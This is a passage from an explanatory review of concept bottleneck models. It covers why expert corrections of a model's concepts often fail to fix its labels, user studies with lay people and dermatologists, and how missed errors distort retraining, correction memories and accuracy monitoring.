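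The researchers ran the test on concepts labelled by software, a common way to avoid the cost of human annotation. Some of the labels came from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The last two columns of the table average over the three limits and cover only the robots that received corrections.

| Concepts | Accuracy, no corrections | Accuracy, all true corrections | Change from true values | Change from the model's own rounded answers |
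|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven true concepts | 84.5% | 92.0% | +25.4 points | 0.0 points |
| Human list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | −14.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | −7.8 points | −7.8 points |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | −5.2 points | −5.2 points |

On all three automatic sets, true corrections lowered accuracy, and most or all of the loss also occurred when the answers stayed the same. The models relied on information in the exact size of each output, which any correction erased.

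Two real datasets gave similar results. On Derm7pt, a set of skin-lesion images with seven features, correcting clinician-annotated concepts raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. With automatic labels, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after two corrections and returned to 68.8% after all seven. On photographs of 25 bird species, the accuracy of a model with automatic labels fell from 84.8% to 44.5% when the researchers corrected every concept, though they ran this test only once.

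Before corrections, the bird model with automatic labels was more than twice as accurate as the one with human annotations, which scored 39.6%. An expert can't improve the model with automatic labels, but a developer who compared the two models' accuracy only before corrections would choose it.

### Concepts missing from the list

An expert can correct only the concepts that the developers listed. To test how much this matters, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the single concept for pointy or flat feet with six specific foot shapes, the only ones in the training images. Annotators might write such a list after looking at a limited sample. The test images contained ten shapes, and 40% of the robots in them had one of the four new shapes.

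For a robot with an unfamiliar foot, the correct answer for all six foot concepts is "absent". The expert can see that the foot is pointy but has nowhere to record this, even though pointy feet count for more than any other feature. When every listed concept was corrected, the model was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. With the original concept for pointy feet, it was right on 91% and 93%, respectively.

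One remedy is to let information from the image bypass the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this is often necessary. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses only the listed concepts will be less accurate than an ordinary neural network. In Espinosa Zarlenga's test on a bird dataset with only 22 concepts, a model that received only the concepts was right on 47.6% of photographs. A model that also received 500 unlabelled values taken from the image was right on 73.3%, and the two models detected the concepts with almost equal accuracy.

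Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra values carry the information about the label that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept stays in that concept's own value, where a correction can change it. Developers can encourage this by penalizing the model during training for errors it still makes when every concept has its true value. Large models of this kind barely responded to corrections when trained without the penalty, but when trained with it they became more accurate as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected more concepts.

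A bypass helps only if the label predictor can use the information that passes through it. In the robot experiment, a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one probability, encoded whether an unfamiliar foot was pointy. A separate classifier could identify this from the numbers with 99% accuracy when trained on robots with unfamiliar feet, but with only 30% to 90% accuracy when trained on robots with familiar ones. The CEM's own label predictor had also been trained only on familiar feet and made little use of the information. None of the three bypass designs that the researchers tested beat the ordinary network on this task, even after perfect corrections.

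### Training models for partial correction

The penalty that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends applies when every concept is correct, but few experts would check hundreds of concepts. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when only some concepts have been corrected. They call a set of true corrections harmful if it raises the model's *loss*, the measure of error that training minimises, above its level before any corrections. They prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model meets the second condition for benign leakage exactly and comes arbitrarily close to meeting the first. Both conditions describe what information the values carry, but harm also depends on how the label predictor responds to combinations it has never seen. A correction can produce such a combination because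 it changes the concept but leaves the extra values as they were.

The researchers' main experiment used bird models, each with a bypass and 50 concepts. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. In models trained with the penalty on full correction, correcting every concept lowered the loss slightly on average, but 91.2% of the orders included at least one harmful point. Harm was more common when the listed concepts explained less of the label.

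The 91.2% figure exaggerates the harm because it includes cases where average loss rose only slightly at one of 50 steps. The largest increases averaged 0.0054, compared with an average increase of 0.0198 after full correction in models trained without a penalty. The result shows that a model that improves with full correction can still get slightly worse after some partial corrections, but it doesn't show that most partial corrections produce wrong labels.

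Verghese and colleagues added a second penalty. During training, the software picks a random set of concepts that already have their true values, corrects one more, and penalises the model if the loss rises. The penalty does not adjust the concept predictions, so training can't reduce it by making those predictions less accurate. With this penalty, harmful points occurred in 51.4% of the orders, the largest increases fell to an average of 0.0004, and accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%.

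All the corrections in these experiments were true. Training a model to respond well to true corrections may make it more vulnerable to false ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models whose predictions depended more on their concepts gained more accuracy from true corrections and lost more from false ones. A developer would therefore need to know how often experts are wrong before deciding how strongly a model should respond to their corrections.

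### Unfamiliar images

Experts may be most useful on images unlike those in training, such as a noisy X-ray that a radiologist can still read. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added random black and white specks to test images and then supplied the true concepts. Once every concept was correct, an ordinary CBM was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because its label predictor received the same input for both.

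The CEM's accuracy stayed well below the level for clean images, because its concept values still carried information from the noisy image after every correction. The researchers call this *leakage poisoning*. The bypass compensates for missing concepts on familiar images, but on unfamiliar ones it brings errors into the prediction that the expert can't correct.

The proposed model, MixCEM, reduces the bypass when the concept detectors are uncertain, which they tend to be on unfamiliar images. It multiplies the extra information for each concept by 1 − *H*, where *H* is the uncertainty of the detector's probability on a scale from 0 to 1. A probability of 50% gives *H* = 1, which blocks the extra information, while 98% gives *H* = 0.14, which lets 86% of it through. MixCEM gained much more from corrections on noisy images than the CEM did, and was about as accurate on clean ones. It did not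 always recover fully when concepts were missing from the list, and it can't help if the noise also prevents the expert from recognising the concepts.

The form of the label predictor also affects how well corrections restore accuracy. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) tested very noisy inputs on tasks where the researchers knew the true rule, and found that models could recover their accuracy through true corrections if their label predictor had the same form as the rule.

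### When one wrong concept changes the answer

In the robot task, a wrong concept often leaves the label unchanged because other features outweigh it. Skirzyński and colleagues also built a task in which a model decides whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. Each of the 27 concepts is true if a particular row, column or block contains every digit once. The board is valid only if all 27 are true, so the others cannot outweigh a false one. Checking that an official form is complete has the same structure.

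On a valid board, a single false report of a violation makes the answer wrong. The concept detectors were 97.5% accurate on sharp images, but a quarter of the boards had at least one wrong concept. On blurred images, the detectors were 92.3% accurate, and 59% of boards had at least one wrong concept. If the errors were independent, these shares would be about 50% and 89%. The actual shares are lower because errors cluster, since one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once. If a misread digit causes three false violations on a valid board, correcting only one or two of them leaves the answer wrong under the strict rule.

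The researchers supplied only true corrections in this task, but we can calculate the effect of a fallible expert. Assuming independent errors, an expert who is right 80% of the time and checks all 27 concepts of a valid board would get them all right about once in 400 boards. An expert who is right 99% of the time would do so on 76% of boards.

Even with accurate corrections, the model could not always classify a board. It did so only when it was confident enough to meet a 99% accuracy target, and left the other boards to a person. On sharp images, it classified 79.8% of boards without help and 88.5% when someone could verify every concept on the remaining boards. After subtracting the effort of verification, the work saved rose slightly from 79.8% to 81.9% with up to three checks per board, then fell to 74.5% with unlimited checks.

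About 42% of the boards that the model had left to a person remained undecided even with every concept correct. The label predictor had learned the rule imperfectly, and gave boards with two violations an average 89% probability of being valid. Correcting concepts cannot fix the learned rule, but developers who know the correct rule can write it into the model. In a separate test, the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels. The model with the built-in rule lost no accuracy, while one that had to learn the rule lost about five points.

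## What people do when they can correct a model's concepts

Researchers usually simulate the expert who corrects a CBM, as in the robot experiment. Even the "Clinician Intervention" experiment in *NeRD* (2026), a paper on a model for diagnosing skin lesions, involved no clinicians. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) describes a similar test on cancer scans as idealized and recommends trying the method with radiologists.

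Two research teams have tested CBMs with real people. In both cases, people left many wrong concepts uncorrected, and correcting concepts did not reliably lead to a better answer.

### Sorting emails and sparrows

For *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) recruited 705 people in the UK online. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person judged ten items, which the researchers chose so that the model got eight right.

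Each model used six concepts. The email concepts included time pressure and a request for a reply, and the bird concepts included a striped chest and a white throat. Participants saw each concept as a box, blue if the model had detected it and grey if not. Those who could edit the concepts could switch one by clicking its box, and the model then recalculated its label. Participants still gave the final answer themselves.

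| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On the emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, and the three did not differ significantly. On the sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, and neither did significantly better than people who saw just the label. The last two rows are the cleanest test of editing, because both groups saw the same information and only one could change it. The two groups differed by at most one point.

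The model alone would have scored 80% on these items, so people with editable concepts improved on it slightly. They were right about 89% of the sparrows that the model labelled correctly and 60% of those it got wrong. In the formula for reviewed accuracy, *f* was therefore 11% and *d* was 60%. The false override rate, *f*, was below the break-even rate of 15%, so review added about three percentage points to accuracy.

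The model's help may still have made people worse at spotting its mistakes, as the mammography tool did for the readers in the eye-tracking study. Judging from the published percentages, unaided participants got about 70% of the misclassified birds right, compared with just over half for people who saw the label, with or without fixed concepts. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The unaided group may also have been unusually attentive, because the researchers excluded 38% of recruits from the sparrow experiment, mostly for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those who failed had been working without help.

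On the emails, seeing the concepts did seem to protect people from misleading labels. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its label were right 55% of the time. People who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, about as often as people who worked without the model.

### How many wrong concepts people corrected

Participants who could edit the concepts changed 22% of the wrongly detected ones in the emails and 33% in the photographs. They also changed 9% of the correctly detected concepts in the emails and 5% in the photographs. Most of the wrong concepts were left unchanged, although the instructions had asked participants to fix them even when they agreed with the label.

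These rates are shares of individual concept values, although captions in the appendix describe them as shares of trials. Each participant saw 60 values, and those judging emails made 6.87 changes on average. That is 11%, which lies between the rates for right and wrong values, as expected if the rates are shares of values. The rates count any value that someone changed at least once, even if a second click restored the original, so the final lists may have contained even fewer corrections.

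About a third of the participants never changed a concept (31 of 87 on the emails and 30 of 86 on the sparrow photographs). The others corrected about a third of the wrong values in the emails and half of those in the photographs.

Participants changed 22% of the wrong email values and 9% of the right ones, so an average of 6.87 changes means that no more than about a fifth of the values were wrong. If exactly a fifth were wrong, the average participant changed between two and three wrong values and more than four right ones, which made the lists less accurate. On the sparrows, editing improved the lists if more than 13% of the values were wrong. It probably did improve them, because the detectors were wrong on nearly four in ten values across the wider set of test images.

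Some of the changes were experiments, since the instructions also invited people to click a box to see what would happen. Language models had produced the reference labels for the emails, so some of those labels may have been debatable.

Wrong concepts can also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow task, people who could not edit the concepts became less likely to accept a correct label as more concepts were wrongly detected, while people who could edit them did not. The two trends differed significantly, but neither was significant on its own. On both tasks, participants who had used the editing function were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the model could outperform a novice. This was the only one of eight trust statements on which the groups differed.

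### Whether editing made people more accurate

Participants were right on 88% of the sparrows for which they changed a concept and 79% of those for which they changed nothing. On the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. When Bogani and colleagues left out people who never edited a concept, sparrow accuracy in the group that could edit concepts rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the label.

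Self-selection could explain the improvement on the birds. People who click on the boxes may also look harder at the birds, and they would do better with any kind of support. The comparison is also unfair because it leaves out the least engaged third of one group but keeps everyone in the other. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable one on the emails.

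Their appendix makes this reply less convincing. After the exclusion, the editable group's odds of a right answer rose from 1.98 to 2.69 times those of unaided people on the sparrows, and from 1.65 to 2.04 times on the emails. The rise on the emails is not negligible, yet changing a concept in a particular email brought no detectable benefit. The most likely explanation for that rise is that people who edited concepts were already better at the task.

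Better evidence comes from looking only at people who edited at least one concept during the experiment. Their odds of a right answer were 2.9 times as high on birds whose concepts they edited as on birds whose concepts they left alone. Differences between people who edit and people who never do can't account for this. But participants may have looked more carefully at some birds, and both edited more and answered better on those. The comparison between fixed and editable concepts avoids these problems, and it showed almost no benefit from making concepts editable.

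### Doctors diagnosing skin lesions

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran the only one of these experiments that tested experts, in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged whether the lesions in ten photographs were melanomas or seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless growths. They saw the model's label and its values for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and could change each value with a slider from 0 to 1. Half of them also saw heatmaps. The model was right about seven of the ten lesions.

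Seven of the twelve doctors used the sliders, making 93 interventions. Only 44 switched a concept between present and absent, and only 14 changed the model's label. The researchers classified 48 as attempts to correct an error. In the other 45, doctors moved a slider repeatedly or left it at an intermediate value, which suggests they were unsure or exploring how the model worked.

The doctors' final answers were right 78.3% of the time, about eight percentage points above the model. The published figures imply that they rejected roughly half of the model's wrong labels and a tenth of its right ones. But nobody diagnosed the lesions without the model, so we can't tell whether it made the doctors more or less accurate. Accuracy was 78.6% among doctors who intervened and 78.0% among those who didn't. It was 81.7% with heatmaps and 75.0% without, a difference of four answers out of 60.

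Doctors didn't intervene in 88 of the 120 readings, and in these they agreed with the model's label 81.8% of the time. In the other 32, they agreed with its original label 65.6% of the time. The researchers compare both figures with the model's 70% accuracy and conclude that doctors trusted it too much when they didn't intervene.

That conclusion may be right, but the comparison is weak because the 70% covers all ten photographs. If doctors mostly used the sliders when something looked wrong, the model would have been right more often in the readings where they didn't use them, and more agreement would have been justified. Agreeing with a model 70% of the time isn't evidence of good judgement either, since a doctor's accuracy depends on which labels they reject as well as how many.

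### Lay people playing Blackjack

In a second experiment, Furby and colleagues had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with advice from a CBM. The concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total of the player's hand, and the label was the best move according to a strategy guide. One model gave the right move for 98.9% of test hands. The researchers trained the other on cards with different designs for aces and sevens, so it misread some of the cards in the game and gave the right move for only 81.3%. It still got 96.4% of the concept values right, so a few concept errors led to many wrong moves.

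Each group in the table had 13 players. The last two rows split the players in the groups with editable concepts by whether they used those concepts.

| Support | Accuracy with the better model | Accuracy with the worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, player never intervened | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable concepts, player intervened | 83.8% | 84.3% |

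Players with the better model would have done much better by always following it. They agreed with it on only about 80% of moves, perhaps because some had strategies of their own. Players with the worse model agreed with it on 74.6% of moves, again below the model's accuracy. Showing the concepts improved accuracy compared with showing only the move. Intervening seemed to help with the worse model but not with the better one, which makes sense because the better model had almost nothing to correct. But players chose whether to intervene, and the difference between those who did and those who didn't was not statistically significant.

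Players agreed with the model more often when they intervened, and Furby and colleagues warn that this can become overtrust. For example, a player could replace a correct card total with a wrong one. The model would then recommend a move that suits the wrong total, and the player may take it as independent support for what they already thought. With the better model, interventions made the recalculated moves less accurate. Some of that was deliberate exploration, since players reversed 60 of the 243 interventions across both models.

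### Which concepts people can check

Bogani and colleagues think editing worked better on the sparrows partly because people can see whether a chest is striped, whereas the "operational tone" of an email is a matter of opinion. Two of the researchers who wrote the concept definitions labelled the concepts independently, and agreed on 90% of them for the birds and 74% for the emails. So when a participant changes an email concept that matched the reference label, the new value may be as defensible as the label.

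The researchers also made the bird concepts easier to check than usual by using only photographs that showed every relevant part of the bird, checking the labels by hand and limiting the list to six concepts. The doctors had 22 sliders in a scrolling list, and when they intervened on a photograph they changed two or three concepts on average.

It is harder to say how far dermatologists agree on the concepts in Furby and colleagues' experiment. *SkinCon* (2023), which introduced the dataset, reports that independent dermatologists agreed with its labels 94% of the time. But 26 of the 48 concepts appear in 50 or fewer of the 3,230 images in the larger part of the dataset. If two dermatologists each marked such a concept on a random 2% of images, they would agree on about 96% of the images by chance. Furby and colleagues dropped the rarest concepts, so the 94% doesn't show how often two of their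 doctors would agree that a lesion has scale.

The input method also matters. Bogani and colleagues criticize the sliders in the earlier experiments because a value such as 0.6 has no clear meaning for a concept that is either present or absent. Their own boxes avoid this problem but don't show how strongly the model detected each concept.

### Why correct concepts need not give a correct label

The doctors' interventions generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept values, but mostly did not improve the model's labels. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model weighted the concepts differently than the doctors did. Suppose a lesion has a score of 1.0, any positive score means malignant, and the model gives scale a weight of −0.3. If a doctor who regards scale as strong evidence of a keratosis raises its value from 0 to 1, the score falls only to 0.7, and the label remains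 malignant even though the concept value is now correct. The actual interventions were smaller, changing a value by 0.48 on average.

The training data may explain such a mismatch. The model had learned to separate malignant lesions from the other skin conditions in the dataset, whereas the doctors had to tell melanoma from one particular harmless growth. The features that best separate those two are not necessarily the ones that matter most across the whole dataset. The doctors also corrected only two or three concepts, so they may have left other errors that still determined the label.

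The model classified 92.3% of test emails correctly. When the researchers gave its label predictor the reference values for every concept, accuracy rose only to 93%. On the sparrows, the same correction would have raised accuracy from 81.4% to 100%. This difference could explain why editing was associated with better answers on the sparrows but not on the emails, even if people found the two sets of concepts equally easy to check. The two tasks also differed in familiarity, so the experiments can't separate these explanations.

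Even on the sparrows, participants could not have entered a perfect list, because the label predictor used values from −1 to 1 and people saw only whether a value was above or below zero. Suppose the detector gives "striped chest" a value of 0.1, which turns the box blue. Someone who sees bold stripes would leave the box alone, and the model would continue to treat the stripes as barely present. Clicking the box would change the value to −1, and clicking again would restore 0.1, so the participant has no way to confirm the stripes by raising the value to 1.

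### What twelve doctors and hundreds of lay people can show

The experiment with doctors is too small to show much about how experts respond to a model's mistakes, because the model was wrong on only three photographs, which gave 36 readings. The doctors also had no patient history and only one image of each lesion, so they lacked much of the private information that lets an expert improve on a model. Bogani and colleagues add that the experiment can't separate the effects of the label, the concepts and the sliders, because it had no comparison groups who worked without the model, saw only its label, or saw concepts they couldn't change.

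The experiments with lay people have many more participants but not many more model errors. The misclassified examples came from a pool of six for the 363 people who sorted emails and a pool of four for the 342 who sorted sparrows. Other errors might be much easier or harder to spot. These experiments are more informative about how people use an editing function, and the doctors used it similarly. Five of the twelve doctors never changed a concept, compared with about a third of the people sorting emails or sparrows and 29 of the 52 Blackjack players who were able to change one.

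Lay participants and doctors may leave wrong concepts uncorrected for different reasons. A lay participant may not have noticed the error, or may not know how to judge the bird without the model. A dermatologist can recognise a melanoma directly, enter the diagnosis and ignore the concept list, and the doctors did report giving the model's predictions little weight. The person's answer was final in all these experiments, so a doctor could leave a concept wrong without affecting the recorded diagnosis. In a system that acts on the model's recalculated label, the same doctor would have to find and correct the wrong concepts, and even then the model's weights might not turn the corrections into the diagnosis the doctor had already made.

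## How corrections and missed errors shape later models and reviewers

A doctor can record the right diagnosis but leave a wrong concept value uncorrected. If the hospital later trains a model on the stored concept values, that wrong value becomes a training label. Hospitals can also reuse corrections on similar cases, or score a model against the answers reviewers approved. All these uses treat reviewers' mistakes, and the model errors they missed, as correct.

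### Reusing a correction on similar cases

In an ordinary CBM, a correction affects one case, and the model repeats its mistake on the next. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* proposes a *concept bottleneck memory model* (CB2M), which stores corrections and reuses them:

1. When an expert corrects a case, the software stores the new concept values along with the case's *encoding*, the list of numbers from which the last layer of the detector network computes the concepts.
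2. For each new case, the software finds the stored encoding closest to the new one.
3. If the distance between them is below a set limit, the software copies the stored correction to the new case and recomputes the label.
4. If no stored case is close enough, the model predicts as usual.

A higher limit lets the software reuse each correction on more cases, but the added cases are less like the original. The researchers therefore looked for the highest limit at which copied corrections did not lower accuracy. They used true concept values both to set the limit and to simulate the expert in their tests.

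In one test, they stored corrections for bird photographs and applied them to blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered copies. Where the software reused a correction, accuracy in identifying species rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. Across all the altered photographs, it rose from 64.8% to 69.1%, which implies that the software reused corrections on about one in 20. Retraining the CBM on the same corrections did better, reaching 74.7%.

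Matching a photograph to an altered copy of itself is much easier than matching one patient's lesion to another's. A fairer test used different images for the stored and new cases. The models classified handwritten digits as odd or even after training on very few nines. Accuracy rose from 91.2% to 94.0% with the memory and from 91.2% to 91.8% with retraining.

None of these tests included a mistaken correction, but the steps above show how the software would apply one. Suppose a dermatologist overlooks the dots in a melanoma and sets their value to 0. The software stores this correction and sets dots to 0 in every later lesion that matches. If 30 lesions match and 20 of them have dots, one oversight causes 20 more wrong values, even if no expert has looked at any of those lesions.

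The mistaken correction would also interfere with the second function of a CB2M, which is to flag new cases that closely resemble stored mistakes so that an expert can check them. The software records every corrected case as a mistake by the model. If the model was right about the dots, the CB2M now flags similar cases that the model also gets right.

The paper warns that a malicious user could store false corrections. It adds that developers can inspect the memory and delete a bad correction, but can't easily remove one from a retrained model. Someone has to notice the bad correction first, though. The paper also suggests combining several nearby corrections instead of copying the closest. If three independent corrections each have a 20% chance of being wrong, a majority vote has a 10.4% chance of being wrong. The benefit would be smaller if one dermatologist made all three, because someone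 who overlooks faint dots once may well overlook them again.

### Retraining on reviewed answers

When developers retrain a model on reviewed answers, the errors that reviewers missed may do more damage than the ones they introduced. The physician in the opening example reviewed 1,000 scans and left 105 wrong answers: 50 errors they missed, 10 errors they replaced with another wrong answer, and 45 correct answers they changed to wrong ones. The 50 missed errors probably follow a pattern that a new model can learn, because they all came from the old model, while the 45 introduced by the physician may be scattered across many kinds of scan.

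The rate at which reviewers detect errors can determine whether a new model repeats them. Suppose the old model always gets one recognisable kind of scan wrong, there are two possible answers, and the new model learns whichever answer is more common in the stored labels. The new model will get all of these scans right if reviewers correct 60% of them, but all of them wrong if reviewers correct only 40%, in which case the corrections have no effect on it. Many of the experiments with planted errors found detection rates below half.

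Stored outcomes can be misleading even when nobody enters a wrong label. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) considers a model that wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care is terminally ill. Clinicians move the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the hospital's records now make the prediction look correct. A model updated on such records learns to repeat the error, which the researchers call *error amplification*.

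Adam and colleagues simulated this with about 31,000 samples from real hospital records, using models that predict death within 48 hours. They trained the models on data from 1996 to 1998, then updated them every year and tested each update on the following year's patients, up to 2019. Whenever a model falsely predicted death, they changed the stored outcome to death. This is a deliberate worst case, in which clinicians follow every false prediction and every one of those patients dies. The models became worse at predicting the true outcomes, and they warn that such a model can seem stable, or even improving, when a hospital tests it on the altered outcomes.

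The threshold for predicting death made a large difference. The threshold with the best initial F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, falsely predicted death for 19% of survivors. A stricter threshold that did so for 9% gave better predictions on average after 2002. An earlier paper from the same group, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, found that AUC is misleading for comparing deployed models under these conditions, and that the false positive rate is a more reliable sign of the problem.

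Adam and colleagues also simulated partial correction. One model falsely predicted death for 20% of survivors, but half of those errors, chosen at random, did not reach the records. It degraded considerably less than a model with a 10% false positive rate and no correction, although both corrupted about the same number of outcomes at the first update. Their explanation is that a stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas random correction removes errors of every kind.

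The simulation seems encouraging for human review, but the benefit may be smaller in practice because reviewers don't correct errors at random. If they catch the obvious errors and miss the plausible ones, the remaining errors will still form a pattern.

Even when developers measure overall accuracy correctly, it can hide the damage. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) simulated 90 rounds of retraining on images, with the model labelling either 50% or 80% of the new ones. The model's tendency to predict "dog" too often grew in both cases, and faster at 80%. Yet accuracy rose by 2.4% in the 50% case and 1.6% in the 80% case, because the training set had become ten times as large. No person checked the labels, so the simulation shows what happens without review.

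Real reviewers don't always come to agree more with the model. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), people labelled social media posts using suggestions from models that kept learning from each person's labels. After 40 posts, every personalised model disagreed with the original on at least ten posts. Such a model could reinforce its user's mistakes, but one person whose model had changed a lot accepted fewer suggestions than before, and the person who accepted the most had a model that had changed less.

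Correct predictions can also corrupt later training data. Suppose a model correctly warns that a patient is deteriorating, and prompt treatment saves them. The records show a high-risk patient who survived, so a new model may learn that such patients are safe. If the new model replaces the old one, clinicians lose the warning that led to the treatment. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains why replacing a score that already guides treatment leads to miscalibrated predictions.

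Colacci (2025) suggests in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* that leaving out outcomes the deployed model may have influenced could reduce the contamination. But a warning system mostly influences the sickest patients, so a model trained without them would have little data on the people it most needs to recognise.

### Scoring a model against reviewed answers

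Hospitals can monitor a model cheaply by counting how often reviewers leave its answer unchanged. Reviewers agree with the model when they accept a right answer, which happens in *a*(1 − *f*) of all cases, and when they miss a wrong one, which happens in (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*). The model's *apparent accuracy* is therefore:

apparent accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

The formula and the examples that follow are arithmetic, not published findings. The table assumes a model with 90% accuracy, a 5% false override rate and two possible answers.

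| Model errors that reviewers catch | Model's apparent accuracy | True accuracy of the reviewed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.5% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 80% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 100% | 85.5% | 95.5% |

When reviewers catch fewer of a model's errors, the model appears more accurate while patients receive worse answers. If reviewers stop overriding the model, its apparent accuracy is 100%.

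The same measure can lead a hospital to buy the worse of two models. Suppose one model is 90% accurate, and reviewers catch 80% of its errors because they are obvious. The other is 85% accurate, but reviewers catch only 20% of its errors because they look plausible. If reviewers also wrongly override 5% of each model's correct predictions, the better model appears to be 87.5% accurate and the worse one 92.8%.

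Changes over time are just as ambiguous. The radiologists that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed rejected far fewer of their tool's flags by the second year. A hospital that scored the flags against the radiologists' reports would have seen a large improvement in the tool's apparent accuracy, even if the tool had not changed.

Experts who read the cases without seeing the model's output avoid this problem, but they also make mistakes. If a panel is right 95% of the time and models are scored against its verdicts, a model that is always right scores 95%, and a model that copies all the panel's mistakes but is otherwise right scores 100%. A model may well copy those mistakes if it learned from labels by similar experts. Adding panel members reduces the effect of random individual mistakes, but not of shared ones, such as missing a clot too faint for any radiologist to see.

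*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found this effect in widely used test sets. On wrongly labelled items, models with more capacity to fit their training data did better than simpler ones when scored against the original labels, but worse against the corrected labels. A slightly higher rate of label errors would have made the tests favour the wrong model. People also made the corrections, so some of those may be wrong.

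Independent outcomes can reveal errors that the model and the experts share. Pathology or long follow-up, for example, can show that a patient had cancer even if every reader cleared the image. But pathologists examine only tissue that someone decided to remove. If the model and the reader both miss a cancer, nobody orders a biopsy, and the case counts as a correct negative until the cancer is found another way.

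Outcomes are also not independent if the model's prediction affected the treatment. Hospitals can avoid this with a *silent trial*, in which the model makes predictions for current patients but clinicians don't see them. The trial fairly measures the model's accuracy before deployment, but as Adam and colleagues note, it can't detect error amplification, which begins only when clinicians act on the predictions.

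### Errors that people keep after the model is gone

Reviewers can learn a model's errors too. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue with dark and light cells. The rule was simple. For half the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. A simulated AI labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly and mislabelled all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

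In an experiment with 199 people recruited online, those who used the AI misclassified 35% of these samples, while those working alone misclassified 6%. Everyone then classified more samples without the AI. Those who had used it still misclassified 18% of samples of the same kind, compared with 5% for the other group. The people who had used the AI also tended to follow its bias on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which they had never seen it label.

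Another experiment, with 197 people, found that practising alone first did not protect them from the AI's errors. People who started without the AI got 7% of the critical samples wrong, then 37% once the AI began making recommendations. People who started with the AI got 37% wrong with it and 33% wrong after it was switched off. About four in five participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations, so noticing that a model is sometimes wrong does not stop people from adopting its errors.

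Vicente and Matute offer two explanations: people may have learned a new rule from the AI's labels, or they may have been slow to start examining the samples carefully again. The second would be less worrying, because the errors should fade with time. The experiments can't distinguish between the two, since the unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one. The participants also had no medical training relevant to the invented disease, and weren't told during the main task whether their answers were right. A dermatologist has years of experience with real lesions and sometimes sees biopsy results, which might correct a habit picked up from a model.

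The same researchers repeated the test with 243 people in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. This time they made the AI fail on samples with 60% dark cells. After they switched it off, people who had used it got 24% of those samples wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it.

A third group heard beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, and got 15% wrong after using the AI. This group did not differ significantly from the people who never had the AI or from the unwarned users. The researchers conclude from the first comparison that the warning helped, but because of the second, this experiment alone is weak evidence that warnings work. In a previous experiment, warned participants made about half as many of these errors as unwarned ones.

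These replications come from one laboratory and use nearly the same task. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI become more biased themselves across a range of tasks. There is much less evidence from clinicians. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions, apparently because they had worked out its criteria.

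If clinicians do learn to repeat a model's errors, a panel of its regular users is a poor reference standard for that model, even when the panel reads the cases without it. The panel's mistakes would partly match the model's, making the model look more accurate than it is.

### Colonoscopy without AI after routine use

Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and some use AI tools that mark suspected ones on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether using such a tool makes endoscopists worse at working without it. They studied 19 endoscopists, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres. After introducing the tool, the centres used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies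 from the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

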